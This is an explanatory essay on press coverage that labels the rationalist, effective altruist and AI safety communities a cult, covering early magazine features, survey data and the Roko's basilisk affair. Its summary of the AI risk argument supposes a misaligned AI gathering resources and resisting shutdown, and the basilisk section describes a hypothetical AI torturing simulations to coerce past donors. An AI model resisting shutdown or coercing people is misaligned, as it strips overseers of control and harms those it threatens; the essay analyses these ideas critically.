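# How journalists have portrayed AI safety and the rationalist community as a cult

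## Who is being described, and what "cult" means in a news story

The rationalist community is a loose movement of people who try to reason better than they naturally would, and many of them believe that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end human life. It grew up around a few blogs in the late 2000s, and its busiest hub is Berkeley, California. Since about 2010, magazines, newspapers, podcasts and newsletters have described it as a cult, a sect or a religion. They have often extended the description to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good efficiently, and to AI safety, a field of research and advocacy. Some of this reporting uncovered serious abuse, while some attributed what happened in a few households to thousands of people on several continents. Readers need to know something about who these people are to tell the two apart, because the groups do share members,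 money and buildings.

### The groups and where they came from

The oldest organisation in the story, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predates the community. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and it took its current name in 2013. It first worked on what it called "friendly AI", the problem of designing a very powerful system that stays safe. By 2023 or 2024 its leaders had concluded that further AI development would, by default, lead to human extinction, and the institute shifted much of its effort to policy and warning the public.

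The community formed around Yudkowsky's writing about how people think. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson started a group blog, Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he launched the forum LessWrong, and according to the EA Forum's entry on the site, he seeded it with his old posts from the blog. Those posts, known as the Sequences, are essays on probability, mental error and AI that many members read as an introduction. In *About Less Wrong*, Yudkowsky gave the forum's purpose as "refining the art of human rationality". From 2010 to 2015 he also wrote a Harry Potter fan novel with a rationalist hero, which brought in many readers. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, an early contributor to LessWrong, drew another large audience with his blog Slate Star Codex. He started it in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021.

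The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) began in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. The two overlapped in people and premises, but MIRI worked on the dangers of AI, while CFAR ran workshops on thinking skills. A separate nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, now runs LessWrong and Lighthaven, a conference venue in a former hotel in downtown Berkeley. Reporters have set many of their recent scenes at Lighthaven.

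Effective altruism (EA) started in Oxford. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per pound or dollar. The movement got its name in 2011. Its early causes included malaria prevention and the treatment of farm animals. Some effective altruists later took up AI, especially the "longtermists", who give great weight to the interests of future generations. EA and the rationalist community overlap most in their work on AI, though a person can give to malaria charities without holding any view about AI.

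AI safety means research and advocacy intended to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. Both movements contributed a good deal to it. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, writes that EA helped shape and fund "parts of" the AI safety movement. Open Philanthropy, an EA-linked funder now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of the larger grants. The field has since spread well beyond its first funders.

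### Four circles that stories merge

Most of the lurid material in the coverage comes from a few dozen people in shared houses in and around Berkeley. Brennan's August 2025 essay, *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, counts "perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs". Some did no damage that Brennan could find. Others left members traumatised, and one, the breakaway group that the press calls the Zizians, has links to several killings. But Brennan also describes Benton House, the first rationalist group house, where a lonely and unemployed young man learned to program and to drive, and came out of his depression. Brennan is a rationalist whose ten or so interviewees included former partners and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These close ties made the interviews unusually candid, but they are also a reason for some caution when Brennan calls the wider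 community "remarkably functional".

The readers of the forum and its sister blog are a far larger circle. LessWrong's volunteer-run census drew 3,083 answers in 2016, its best year, and only 279 in 2024, when the equivalent survey of Alexander's readers drew 5,982. These figures count people willing to fill in a long questionnaire, so the true readership must be bigger. The 2024 LessWrong answers give some idea of how far the typical user lives from a Berkeley group house:

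- About 49% lived in the United States at all.
- 19% lived with roommates, against 40% with a partner or spouse.
- 55% preferred monogamy and 20% polyamory, with the rest unsure or indifferent.
- 15% worked in AI or studied it.

A self-selected sample of 279 people is weak evidence, and a 20% preference for polyamory is unusual. But someone who knew the community only from press coverage would probably have guessed a higher number.

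Effective altruists are a third population, demographically similar to the second. Forlini cites a 2024 survey in which they were 68.8% male and 75% white, with an average age of 32.4. The LessWrong respondents of the same year averaged 32 and were even more male. A reporter who meets both at the same Berkeley party could understandably mistake them for one group, but only 5% of the LessWrong respondents had found the forum through an EA website.

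Finally, there are AI researchers who fear extinction and belong to none of these circles. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award for their work on neural networks, came to this fear after long careers in academic computer science. The heads of AI companies are harder to place. Scribner notes that *Time* found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, but that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. Three days later Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, placed Dario Amodei "among the very first EAs". Torres, a philosopher and a prominent critic of the movement, judges by associations, while Scribner goes by what the Amodeis have called themselves. Much of the argument over who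 belongs to the "cult" depends on which standard is used. Belief alone can't settle membership, since 63% of Americans in a *Politico* poll reported by Forlini thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

In the autumn of 2026, some writers conflated the rationalist community with neighbouring groups. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, recounts that a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and that the warnings he posted online set off a wide public argument about AI. Journalists looked into his background and found rationalists in it. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* soon combined effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism under one abbreviation, "ERL". On the same day, Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, relabelled the rationalist community "the EA formation", although Rao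 has known many of its members for years.

Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, went furthest, calling everyone else in the field "a smokescreen for this core group and their ideas". The newsletter does have evidence of Yudkowsky's influence. He introduced the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, to the investor Peter Thiel, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has credited him with a critical part in the decision to start the company. But a person can take an idea from Yudkowsky without joining anything. The smokescreen claim is also hard to disprove, because any researcher with no connection to Berkeley becomes further proof of the concealment.

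### The argument about AI

The case for taking the danger from AI seriously is short enough to fit in a news story. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, including making and carrying out plans. Engineers train these systems instead of writing their goals in by hand, and nobody yet has a reliable way to ensure that training produces the intended goals. A capable system with the wrong goals would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. People might then be unable to stop it, and they could lose control of their future or die.

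Critics dispute every step, including whether such systems are near and whether they would have goals in the relevant sense. The important difference between stories is whether they give the steps at all. Forlini gives the central one, that the danger follows "unless methods are found" to keep advanced systems obedient to human instructions and values. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025), a *New York Times* article about Lighthaven, introduces the same fear near the top as one of the Rationalists' "overriding beliefs". Readers of that passage learn what the group believes before they learn why, which makes the belief sound much like a creed.

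The argument also does not depend on longtermism. A Talking Points Memo column presents the rationalists as preoccupied with extinctions that may be centuries or even millions of years away, but the worry described here is about systems that companies are building now, so anyone who cares only about people already alive also has reason to worry. The column calls the popular versions of these philosophies absurd, but unlike many stories, it treats whether AI is safe as a separate question, saying "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

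### Stated, quoted and suggested

The word "cult" gets into a story by one of three routes, and they commit the writer to different things.

- **Stated.** The writer or the headline makes the claim outright, as when d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, put the word in the title of a magazine article about the company.
- **Quoted.** Someone in the story makes the claim, as when Metz quoted Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, asking of the rationalists "how much more cult-y does it have to be".
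- **Suggested.** Nobody uses the word and the description does the work, as when Metz opened by calling Lighthaven "a temple" and lingered on its stained-glass windows.

When a writer states the label outright, readers can ask what the writer means by a cult and which people the evidence covers. The answer is often softer than the headline. D'Ancona, for example, writes in his introduction that presumption can lead a group to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places", which is much vaguer than his title. When the label is quoted, readers can check who said it, since the speaker may be a former member describing a house they lived in or a commentator who has read about it. Suggestion is the hardest to answer because each detail may be accurate, as with the stained glass at Lighthaven, and newspapers won't print a correction to a word like "temple".

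Labels also get stronger as other outlets pick up a story. Metz's article appeared on 4 August 2025. The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley* quoted its opening at length and added the word "cult", which the opening had not used, in the headline. *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), from the local news site SFist, called the movement's ways "arguably cult-y" and reserved "probably actual cult" for a group that had split from it, which the *Times* had left out. ZMD, a member of the community, had the opposite complaint. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD told Metz in person that he was pushing the religion angle "really hard" for a news article. Within about a week, some readers had found the article too kind and others too harsh.

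Scholars of religion have not agreed on a definition of "cult" that a reporter could apply. Many prefer "new religious movement" because they think "cult" mostly expresses the speaker's disapproval, while others reserve "cult" for groups that control and exploit their members.

### The main waves of coverage

- **2007–2016.** Magazine writers visit the Singularity Institute, later MIRI, and CFAR's workshops. Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, becomes a favourite anecdote.
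- **2020–2021.** Scott Alexander takes Slate Star Codex offline in June 2020 because the *New York Times* plans to print his full name. The newspaper publishes its article in February 2021.
- **2023.** Reporters investigate sexual misconduct and psychological harm in the Bay Area scene, a few months after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major funder of EA.
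- **2025.** The Zizian arrests early in the year bring crime reporters to the subject, and Metz's article on Lighthaven follows in August.
- **Autumn 2026.** Coxon resigns in September, and within days officials of the Trump administration attack effective altruism by name. D'Ancona's article appears on 25 November, six days after Anthropic's shares begin trading.

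## The reporter as visitor: magazine features from 2007 to 2016

Most of the early features are travel writing. A reporter went to a conference, a party or a weekend workshop, talked to whoever was willing, and described the visit in chronological order, often including their own bewilderment. When *Harper's* published a long feature in January 2015, one LessWrong reader advised others to judge it as a travelogue, which uses small, odd details to convey how a strange place feels and is less obliged to explain what the institutions there do.

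A reporter who visits in person can notice things that a telephone interview won't bring out, but the people the reporter meets may not be typical. Discover's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), an attendee's account, says that the point of going was to meet interesting people, and that some ticket-holders skipped every talk and milled around the lobby. Magazine articles mostly feature the people who start conversations with strangers, though quieter people are probably more numerous.

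### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Summit, an annual conference, gave reporters their first regular opportunity. MIRI founded it in 2006 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, according to the institute's *Singularity Summit* page. The "singularity" is the point when machines become more intelligent than people and the future becomes unpredictable. Maisonneuve (2010) traces the idea to a 1993 lecture by the novelist Vernor Vinge. Kurzweil popularised a hopeful version, in which people merge with machines around 2045 and no longer have to die.

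The coverage was lighthearted from the start. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, described about 600 "technosavants" in San Francisco's Palace of Fine Arts wondering whether a superior machine would keep them as pets or turn the Earth into raw material for computing. When the summit met in San Jose, TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity* opened with "rapture of the nerds". Speakers made similar jokes. The economist James Miller told the San Jose audience that a rational believer would have stayed at home rather than risk dying on the way and missing utopia.

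Religious wording soon became routine. "The singularity grows nigh," began a dispatch in Reason from a summit in New York. IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* described the "creed of the singularitarians", and Silicon Valley Watcher ran a piece headlined *Is "The Singularity" The Elite Geeks' Version Of "The Rapture"?* Kushner, in *When Humans & Machines Merge*, called Kurzweil the "chief prophet" of a "Techno Rapture". A blogger for The New Atlantis saw "celebrity worship" in how the organisers introduced their big names. The word "cult" also appeared in Forbes (2009), which reported that many computer scientists were sceptical of the singularity and its "cargo-cult enthusiasm". That phrase usually means copying the outward form of something without understanding how it works, so Forbes was mocking the believers' reasoning, not suggesting that anybody controlled them.

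Nearly all of these jokes were about Kurzweil's promise, and a promise of eternal life within the reader's lifetime does sound like religion. Yudkowsky mainly feared that the machines would kill everyone. The two positions overlapped somewhat, because as a young man Yudkowsky had hoped to bring the singularity forward by twenty years. But reporters often mistook him for a follower of Kurzweil and so described him in religious terms too. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan recalls that a 2008 interview went badly because he had taken Yudkowsky for Kurzweil's disciple. He adds that Yudkowsky "is no one's follower".

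A second confusion was between the institute and Singularity University, a separate organisation that Google's co-founder Larry Page helped to set up in 2008. mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google what are their plans* (2013) cites a 2010 *New York Times* article about "the Singularity Institute's opening" as evidence of a serious relationship between the institute and Google's founders, but that article, by Ashlee Vance, was about the university. A reposted copy, *Singularity*, reports that Google had given the university more than $250,000 and that some of the company's earliest employees had given $100,000 each, so the error made a small charity appear to have very rich donors. The two were easy to confuse, since the university later co-produced the summit. The error seems to have been more common among bloggers than in the big features. The *Harper's* and *New York Times Magazine*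 pieces both describe the institute's history correctly.

Some of the summit coverage did include dissenters. The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* quoted Demis Hassabis at the 2010 summit, when he was a neuroscientist at University College London and soon to co-found DeepMind. He was interested in the singularity but did not consider himself a singularitarian. He found the idea "a bit Californian" and thought the singularity was very far away.

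*The Verge* covered the seventh summit in October 2012. The article's opening, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, is set in the auditorium of San Francisco's Masonic Temple. Attendees had paid $795 for two days. Julia Galef, the president of CFAR, stood beneath a giant still from *Blade Runner* of a dying android cradling a dove, and talked about finding meaning in a life that evolution built for copying genes. The article also mentions talks on logic by Google's director of research and on errors of judgement by the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman, but says that the conversation kept drifting back to "the larger, unanswerable questions of life".

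The writer for *The Verge* then said they didn't come away thinking the institute was "some kind of apocalyptic cult". A LessWrong reader wondered how many people would remember the word "didn't" a week later. The worry was reasonable, because other lines in the article encouraged the comparison. A first-time attendee called Kurzweil's entrance "a Jesus moment", and the writer concluded that "making a religion of rationality" could lead clever people to "insane-sounding ideas". But how an idea sounds doesn't show whether it is true. The writer's remark that the institute used fear to raise support is a stronger criticism, though an organisation that expects a catastrophe can hardly ask for money without alarming people. One LessWrong reader found no factual errors in the article. Another made a serious charge in a one-sentence reply, saying that several quotations were invented or credited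 to the wrong people.

### The Observer goes to a party

Nitasha Tiku's cover story for the *New York Observer*, "Faith, Hope, and Singularity: Entering the Matrix with New York's Futurist Set", also from 2012, was set in a living room rather than a conference hall. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Article about LW faith hope and singularity* said that Tiku had come to a private party, announced on a semi-public mailing list, and had talked to guests without telling them she was a reporter. This is one side's account, but if it is right, the guests had grounds for complaint, since people speak differently at a party than in an interview.

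Another member wrote, "And boy howdy, this gal was interested in our sex lives." The article covered polyamory and group cuddling, gave Yudkowsky's IQ as 143, called him "messianic", and directed readers to his online dating profile. Several people in the thread blamed Yudkowsky more than Tiku. They pointed out that he had mentioned his three relationships in the author's notes to his Harry Potter novel, and thought the public face of a charity should be more discreet. Others defended his openness, arguing that a cult leader would hide things. The AI argument hardly came up, which suggests that nobody found Tiku's treatment of it especially good or bad.

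Some commenters wrote "cult" as "phyg", moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, apparently to keep the word from appearing alongside the community's name in search results. So by 2012 members already expected the accusation. One of them thought the press had only a few categories for groups, and that it was a victory for the *Observer* to have chosen "risque" over "nutjob".

A member with experience of several cities said the story was close to a tabloid summary of the Berkeley community, but wrong for London and Edinburgh. The person who had started the thread said it was also wrong for Toronto and Waterloo. Another participant thought readers did not appreciate that "almost nothing in the piece is false". These judgements are compatible, since Tiku seems to have described one social set fairly well and readers elsewhere minded being represented by it.

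Yudkowsky removed the link to the article from the thread, calling it "tabloid reporting" and saying that it was policy not to reward trolling with publicity or a better Google rank. He told the original poster that the link could go back but politely asked that it stay out. Users objected, and the poster restored it with a tag so that search engines would ignore it. This was an early example of managing the press by withholding attention, which later became a wider habit. The attempt to limit the damage from an unflattering article also led to a comparison to a cult, when one commenter read the removal as a sign that the institute had hidden levels, "like say, Scientology".

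### Harper's and the man in the lobby

Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (2015) is the fullest feature of the period. Frank, an editor at the magazine *Triple Canopy*, recounts about nine months among people who wanted to remake the world with technology. He describes himself as a democratic socialist who had been arrested at an Occupy Wall Street march, and he judges everyone he meets by the politics he found there. The subtitle is "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", and the cover line was "Power and Paranoia".

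In June 2013 Frank walked out of a dull talk at a congress on immortality in New York. In the lobby he was "buttonholed" by Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, who delivered a theory of everything. Frank fled, but he came back the next morning to hear more and made Vassar the article's main voice. He interviewed Yudkowsky only once. Vassar appears on both days in New York, then a month later at a CFAR party, in his car, and finally in a hotel corridor, where he is "eating and drinking everything within reach". Vassar tells Frank that only about one person in three thousand still has the skills of reasoning, and that these people will lead a near-total cultural transition between 2020 and 2035.

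Vassar had left the institute's presidency early in 2012, more than a year before he met Frank, and by then he ran a medical research start-up, as Frank makes clear. Choosing him still made some sense, since he had been the institute's public face. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* had called him an "A.I. guru" and quoted his forecast that robots would kill everyone you love unless you all lived forever. But readers who concluded that rationalists talked like Vassar were basing that mostly on Vassar himself. A LessWrong reader called his prominence "inevitable if disappointing". Another, who knew him, admitted to finding his monologues fascinating and supposed that Frank had fallen for them too.

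The religious imagery is subtler than in the summit pieces. Frank calls Vassar an "eschatologist" among "the acolytes of eternal life". A student asks Yudkowsky to inscribe a copy of his novel with "I am who I am", close to God's words to Moses from the burning bush, and Frank doesn't comment on the line. At the end of a CFAR workshop in Berkeley, Andrew Critch, one of the founders, weeps with gratitude for being alive at a time when people can learn these things. But Frank was interested in conviction generally, including his own, and he also writes of the "true believers" in Ethereum, the cryptocurrency project whose politics he found more hopeful.

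*Harper's* served its readers well on AI. Frank explains that a system able to improve itself might become vastly more intelligent than people. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a machine built to make paperclips, which might take apart our bodies for materials. He writes that this would require no malice, "only indifference to humanity". He adds that researchers had reached no consensus on whether such an explosion of intelligence was possible, or on whether a band of rationalists was the best defence against it. Both statements were correct in January 2015, and many later stories left out the second, which is a separate question. Frank mentions Roko's basilisk, the subject of a whole *Slate* article in 2014, only once, in a list of LessWrong jargon.

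### Forty reactionaries

One passage in *Harper's* gives accurate numbers but still leaves an odd impression. Frank cites a 2013 LessWrong survey of 1,636 people and reports that 42 of them, "2.6 percent", were futarchists, who want to use betting markets to guide policy. He then says that forty people "called themselves reactionaries" and describes them as a mixture of ethnonationalists, scientific racists, pickup artists and others, some of whom would like an all-powerful alien named Fnargl to run the world.

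Frank reports that 40 of the survey's 1,636 respondents were reactionaries, but he doesn't give the percentage, which is 2.4%. His sentence about them takes up 53 of the roughly 190 words in which he reports the survey's figures, or 28%. He spends another 37 words on futarchists. The two groups together make up 82 people, about 5% of the sample, and Frank gives no figures for the politics of the other 1,554. A LessWrong commenter noted that liberals and socialists were common on the site, but Frank doesn't mention them in the passage. He goes on to report write-in answers, including one from somebody who favoured autocracy only if they could be the autocrat.

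The reactionaries get 0.6% of the whole article, which runs to about 8,500 words, and that is less than their share of the survey. There was also a case for mentioning them, since a small group of ethnonationalists on a forum devoted to good reasoning is more newsworthy than several hundred liberals. The sentence about them is memorable mainly because the article has "libertarians" in its subtitle and has already quoted Thiel's view that freedom and democracy are incompatible. A reader with those lines in mind may well take the forty as a sign of a larger group, and the article gives no figure that would correct that impression.

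Another commenter found the same effect in a different line. Frank wrote that 78.7% of respondents were straight. The commenter observed that the community would have looked unusually diverse, rather than conventional, if he had written that 21.3% were not. Hardly anyone mentioned the most relevant result in the passage, which was that respondents put unfriendly AI third, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse, when asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill at least 90% of humanity by 2100. This result counts against the view that the forum had a single doomsday creed.

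LessWrong's readers disagreed about the article. "Best article I've seen about this subculture yet," wrote one, and another reported "so many warm fuzzies". Others thought the details that outsiders remembered would do the damage. Frank had written that Yudkowsky grimaced "as if not quite in control of his face", and one reader predicted that subscribers would remember that and forget the argument. The same reader objected to a quotation from Frank's workshop roommate, a Google scientist who found everyone very nice but asked, "If they were effective, rational people, would they be here?" Frank walks outside for air right after this, which makes the remark sound like a verdict. One of the more careful commenters pointed out that members already felt warmly about most of what Frank described, and so would underestimate its effect on strangers.

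Frank joined the discussion himself. He said he had not written the headlines, though he accepted that readers would judge him by them. Editing had removed a lot of material, including a section that compared the community with ordinary start-up culture, and losing that section may have made the rationalists look stranger than they would have beside other people in Silicon Valley. He also said that things he had found weird came to seem normal after months of exposure, which magazine readers don't get. When a reader took his word "overhygienic" as a complaint about the hand sanitiser at CFAR workshops, Frank explained that he meant the group's fussiness about how people formed their beliefs.

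### Four days with CFAR

Jennifer Kahn's "The Happiness Code", published in the *New York Times Magazine* in January 2016, is about a CFAR workshop held the previous summer in San Leandro, near Oakland. The course cost $3,900, and 48 people stayed in one rented house, some on mattresses on the floor. Kahn lived fifteen minutes away and asked several times to sleep at home. Galef told her firmly that she should not, because people got much more out of the workshop when they stayed.

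Workshop sessions ended with a group chant of "3-2-1 Victory!", which Kahn expected to fizzle out but which grew louder. In an exercise on leaving one's comfort zone, a programmer took off his shirt and later went around with a sign reading "Please touch me". Kahn found that the instructor Michael Smith had a "messianic quality", and noted that his father had named him after a character in a Robert Heinlein novel who founds a controversial cult. The name reflects his father's taste in fiction, so it isn't evidence about the workshop.

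Kahn is unusually specific when she uses the word "cultish" in her own voice. She writes that the lack of privacy and free time, the groupthink, and the hint that behaving otherwise was unscientific "felt creepy, even cultish". Readers can see what she objects to and decide how much it bothers them. Another participant, the Microsoft programmer Richard Hua, had independently sensed "a lot of interesting manipulation going on". Anna Salamon, CFAR's executive director, lent this some support when she told Kahn that few people had wanted more accurate beliefs, so "we had to disguise the epistemic rationality content as productivity advice". CFAR began as an attempt to help people think clearly about the danger from AI. A customer who came for help with email might fairly have wanted to know that, though Salamon was hardly hiding the approach, since she described it to the *New York Times*.

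Kahn handles the AI argument less well than Frank does. In a parenthesis, she describes Yudkowsky's fear as being that machines will become sentient, hide it and decide to eliminate us. The argument requires only a capable system with the wrong goals, not a sentient one, and a secretly conscious machine is much easier to laugh at. She also writes that Yudkowsky "is known for proclaiming" an imminent apocalypse and his own role in preventing it, quoting him on both. The LessWrong thread *[link] “The Happiness Code”—New York Times on CFAR* dates both quotations to 2001 or earlier. He did write them, but he was in his early twenties at most, and Kahn's present tense makes them sound current when they were about fifteen years old.

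People in the thread nonetheless rightly judged the article "mostly quite positive". In the weeks after the workshop, Kahn caught herself avoiding work, tried out new habits and "even felt a bit happier". She couldn't tell whether the techniques were responsible or whether anyone would feel better after four days of thinking about their own life. CFAR couldn't tell either, because its *2015 Longitudinal Study* of its workshops had no control group. The study acknowledges this weakness but maintains that the results are useful evidence. Outsiders were more wary. People commenting at the *Times* objected to the price and compared the course to est, a human-potential programme with expensive and intense workshops. On the community site MetaFilter, a reader in the discussion *Becoming an uber-Spock?* singled out the "cloistered atmosphere".

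### Where Frank and Kahn agree

Frank and Kahn attended the same kind of workshop two years apart and described it in much the same way, though he went thinking about Occupy and she went with an interest in self-help. Frank found CFAR "insular" and "witheringly focused on productivity", with talk that always returned to philosophy and maths. Kahn heard no conversation unrelated to rationality, and as far as she could see nobody left the house. Frank described the joy of people who had found their peers after years of isolation, and Kahn noted the cheering. Both found enormous ambition, and one participant at Kahn's workshop called self-help "just the gateway" and saving the world the real goal.

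That agreement is good evidence about the workshops, and the critics who now call the intensity a media invention should take it seriously. It is weaker evidence about the community, because both writers met people who were already keen. CFAR interviewed applicants before admitting them, and by Kahn's time they also had to pay $3,900 and take four days to attend.

A reporter who visits for a few days also can't see what becomes of the people who stay. Kahn met a woman who had recently left a software job in Portland to volunteer for CFAR, and whose commitment to rationality had caused trouble with her family and friends. When she mentioned this, Smith suggested that she make new friends in the rationalist community. The suggestion could have been kindness to a lonely person, or an early step in cutting her off from everyone else she knew. Kahn gives it one sentence, and the workshop ended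 before anyone could find out which it was.

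## How Roko's basilisk became the standard anecdote

Anyone with an internet connection could write about Roko's basilisk, whereas Jennifer Kahn had to spend four days in San Leandro to write about a CFAR workshop. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko proposed that a future AI might torture people who had failed to help create it. Yudkowsky lost his temper, deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years. Writers have retold the story ever since, often as proof that the rationalist community believes in a kind of hell. These events happened, but there is little evidence that more than a small minority of the community ever accepted Roko's argument.

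### The thought experiment

Roko combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas. Coherent extrapolated volition was a proposal that a safe superintelligent AI should aim at roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. Timeless decision theory was an attempt to repair a weakness in the standard account of rational choice.

The weakness shows up in a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets $10, and if both defect, each gets $1, but a lone defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice brings about, recommends it. But suppose the other player is an exact copy of you. The two of you will choose alike, so the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is plainly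 better. Timeless decision theory gets this case right by treating the two choices as linked although neither causes the other. Links of this kind can also hold across time, and Roko used one to construct a threat:

1. A superintelligent AI with good aims will exist one day. People die every day until it does, so it would prefer to have been created sooner.
2. The AI can't change the past, but people living now can try to predict it. If they expect it to punish anyone who knew about the danger from AI and held back money, they may be frightened into giving more.
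3. The threat works only if they have good reason to think the AI will carry it out, long after doing so could change anything. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't bother. One that followed timeless decision theory might, because it would treat its own later choice and their earlier prediction as linked.
4. The AI can model people from before its time well enough to know who held back, and it can punish simulations of those who have died. The people, for their part, must care about a simulation of themselves as they care about themselves.

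Roko thought that such an AI would single out people who had considered this argument, since they were best placed to imagine how it reasons. Merely hearing the argument was therefore supposed to put you in danger, which is why it is called a "basilisk", after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

According to the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, most commenters rejected the idea that the AI would follow through. Once the AI exists, the threat has already served its purpose, so torturing people would waste resources. Even a blackmailer with an exotic decision theory would do best by getting people to believe the threat and then not carrying it out. Yudkowsky later added that a person would need very detailed knowledge of the AI to be blackmailed, and that "literally nobody on Earth" had such knowledge. Refusing on principle to give in also removes any reason to make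 the threat.

A simpler objection to the basilisk is one usually made to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be so much worse than a wasted life of piety. Other gods are possible, including some who punish believers. Likewise, an AI that tortures the people who *did* help to build it is just as easy to imagine. According to the page *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki critical of LessWrong, Roko himself endorsed this refutation in 2020.

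Many retellings reverse Roko's conclusion, which was that nobody should build the kind of AI Yudkowsky had proposed. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring an angry mob to the institute's gates instead of donations, Roko replied that he was "on the side of the mob with pitchforks". He did suggest that worried donors could escape the threat by buying a lottery ticket and firmly resolving to give away the winnings, because on one interpretation of quantum mechanics, some version of the buyer always wins.

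### The reply and the ban

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't usually talk like this, then told Roko, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He went on, partly in capitals, to say that thinking in detail about superintelligent blackmailers was the only thing that could give them a motive to follow through on the blackmail. He said he was banning the post so that it would not give people "horrible nightmares" or give distant superintelligences that motive, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to think about them this way knew enough to be at risk. According to RationalWiki, he deleted everything within four hours.

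The ban made things harder for the people it was meant to protect. RationalWiki's editors say the deleted discussions were full of counterarguments, so frightened readers who went looking for reassurance found removed comments instead. Roko deleted his other posts and left. One user threatened to email right-wing bloggers each time a moderator censored a post, in order to make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. Yudkowsky didn't give in, which was consistent with his advice about blackmail.

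LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015. By then other people had been explaining the affair for five years.

### How the story travelled

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong about an idea so horrible that the site had to censor it. "Yes they really do believe that," the editor wrote. The evidence was Yudkowsky's reaction. Members called the deleted text "the Forbidden Post" until one of them coined "Roko's basilisk" early in 2011. RationalWiki later gave the subject its own page, which was the main source on it for several years because LessWrong's users could not answer on their own forum.

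The page was meant to help worried readers, despite its tone. Its creator explained in the LessWrong discussion *Out of curiosity, what is the fraction of LW posters that believes this is a genuine risk?* that such readers had been sending emails and that "individual email doesn't scale". The emails stopped after the page went up. But the page's editors at first thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. A 2021 copy still opens by comparing the basilisk to an argument for funding AI development, although a passage further down correctly says that Roko was pointing out a flaw.

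On 15 June 2014 someone pasted RationalWiki's paragraph about "serious psychological distress" into a MetaFilter thread, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm* (2014). A month later the columnist David Auerbach brought the story to a general audience in *Slate*, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". In the article, which was more measured than its headline, Auerbach explained that Yudkowsky had censored the basilisk because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he thought the AI would exist. But he also wrote that "at least some of the LessWrong members do believe all of the above", without naming any or saying how many, and repeated a friend's remark that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism".

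Business Insider followed in August and presented the argument's moral as "You better help the robots make the world a better place". But Roko had wanted people to prevent the AI he described from being built. A reader of this version would naturally conclude that LessWrong used the basilisk to recruit or raise money.

The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk later that year, and Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long attack on RationalWiki. In a LessWrong thread, *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, several members despaired of how he handled public relations. One pointed out that nobody had brought up RationalWiki before he did. Another suggested selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Members also complained that people who had discussed the *Slate* article in a LessWrong Facebook group had been removed without warning. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing people for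 stupid comments in general, but he called the basilisk mockers "a perfectly legitimate target". Removing people who had discussed an article on censorship was a poor way to rebut it.

In 2018 the story reached celebrity news. The singer Grimes had put a character called Rococo Basilisk in a 2015 music video, Elon Musk made the same pun, and the two began a relationship. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* explained the joke through Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about playing against someone who can predict your choice. This was a sensible approach, since Newcomb's paradox was one of the problems timeless decision theory was meant to solve.

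Reporters covering the Zizians revived the anecdote in 2025. The *New York Times* said Ziz had been preoccupied with the basilisk, and quoted a fear of being tortured "until the end of the universe" by unfriendly AIs for trying to save the world. This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people who don't try. The quote is still evidence that this kind of idea could badly frighten someone.

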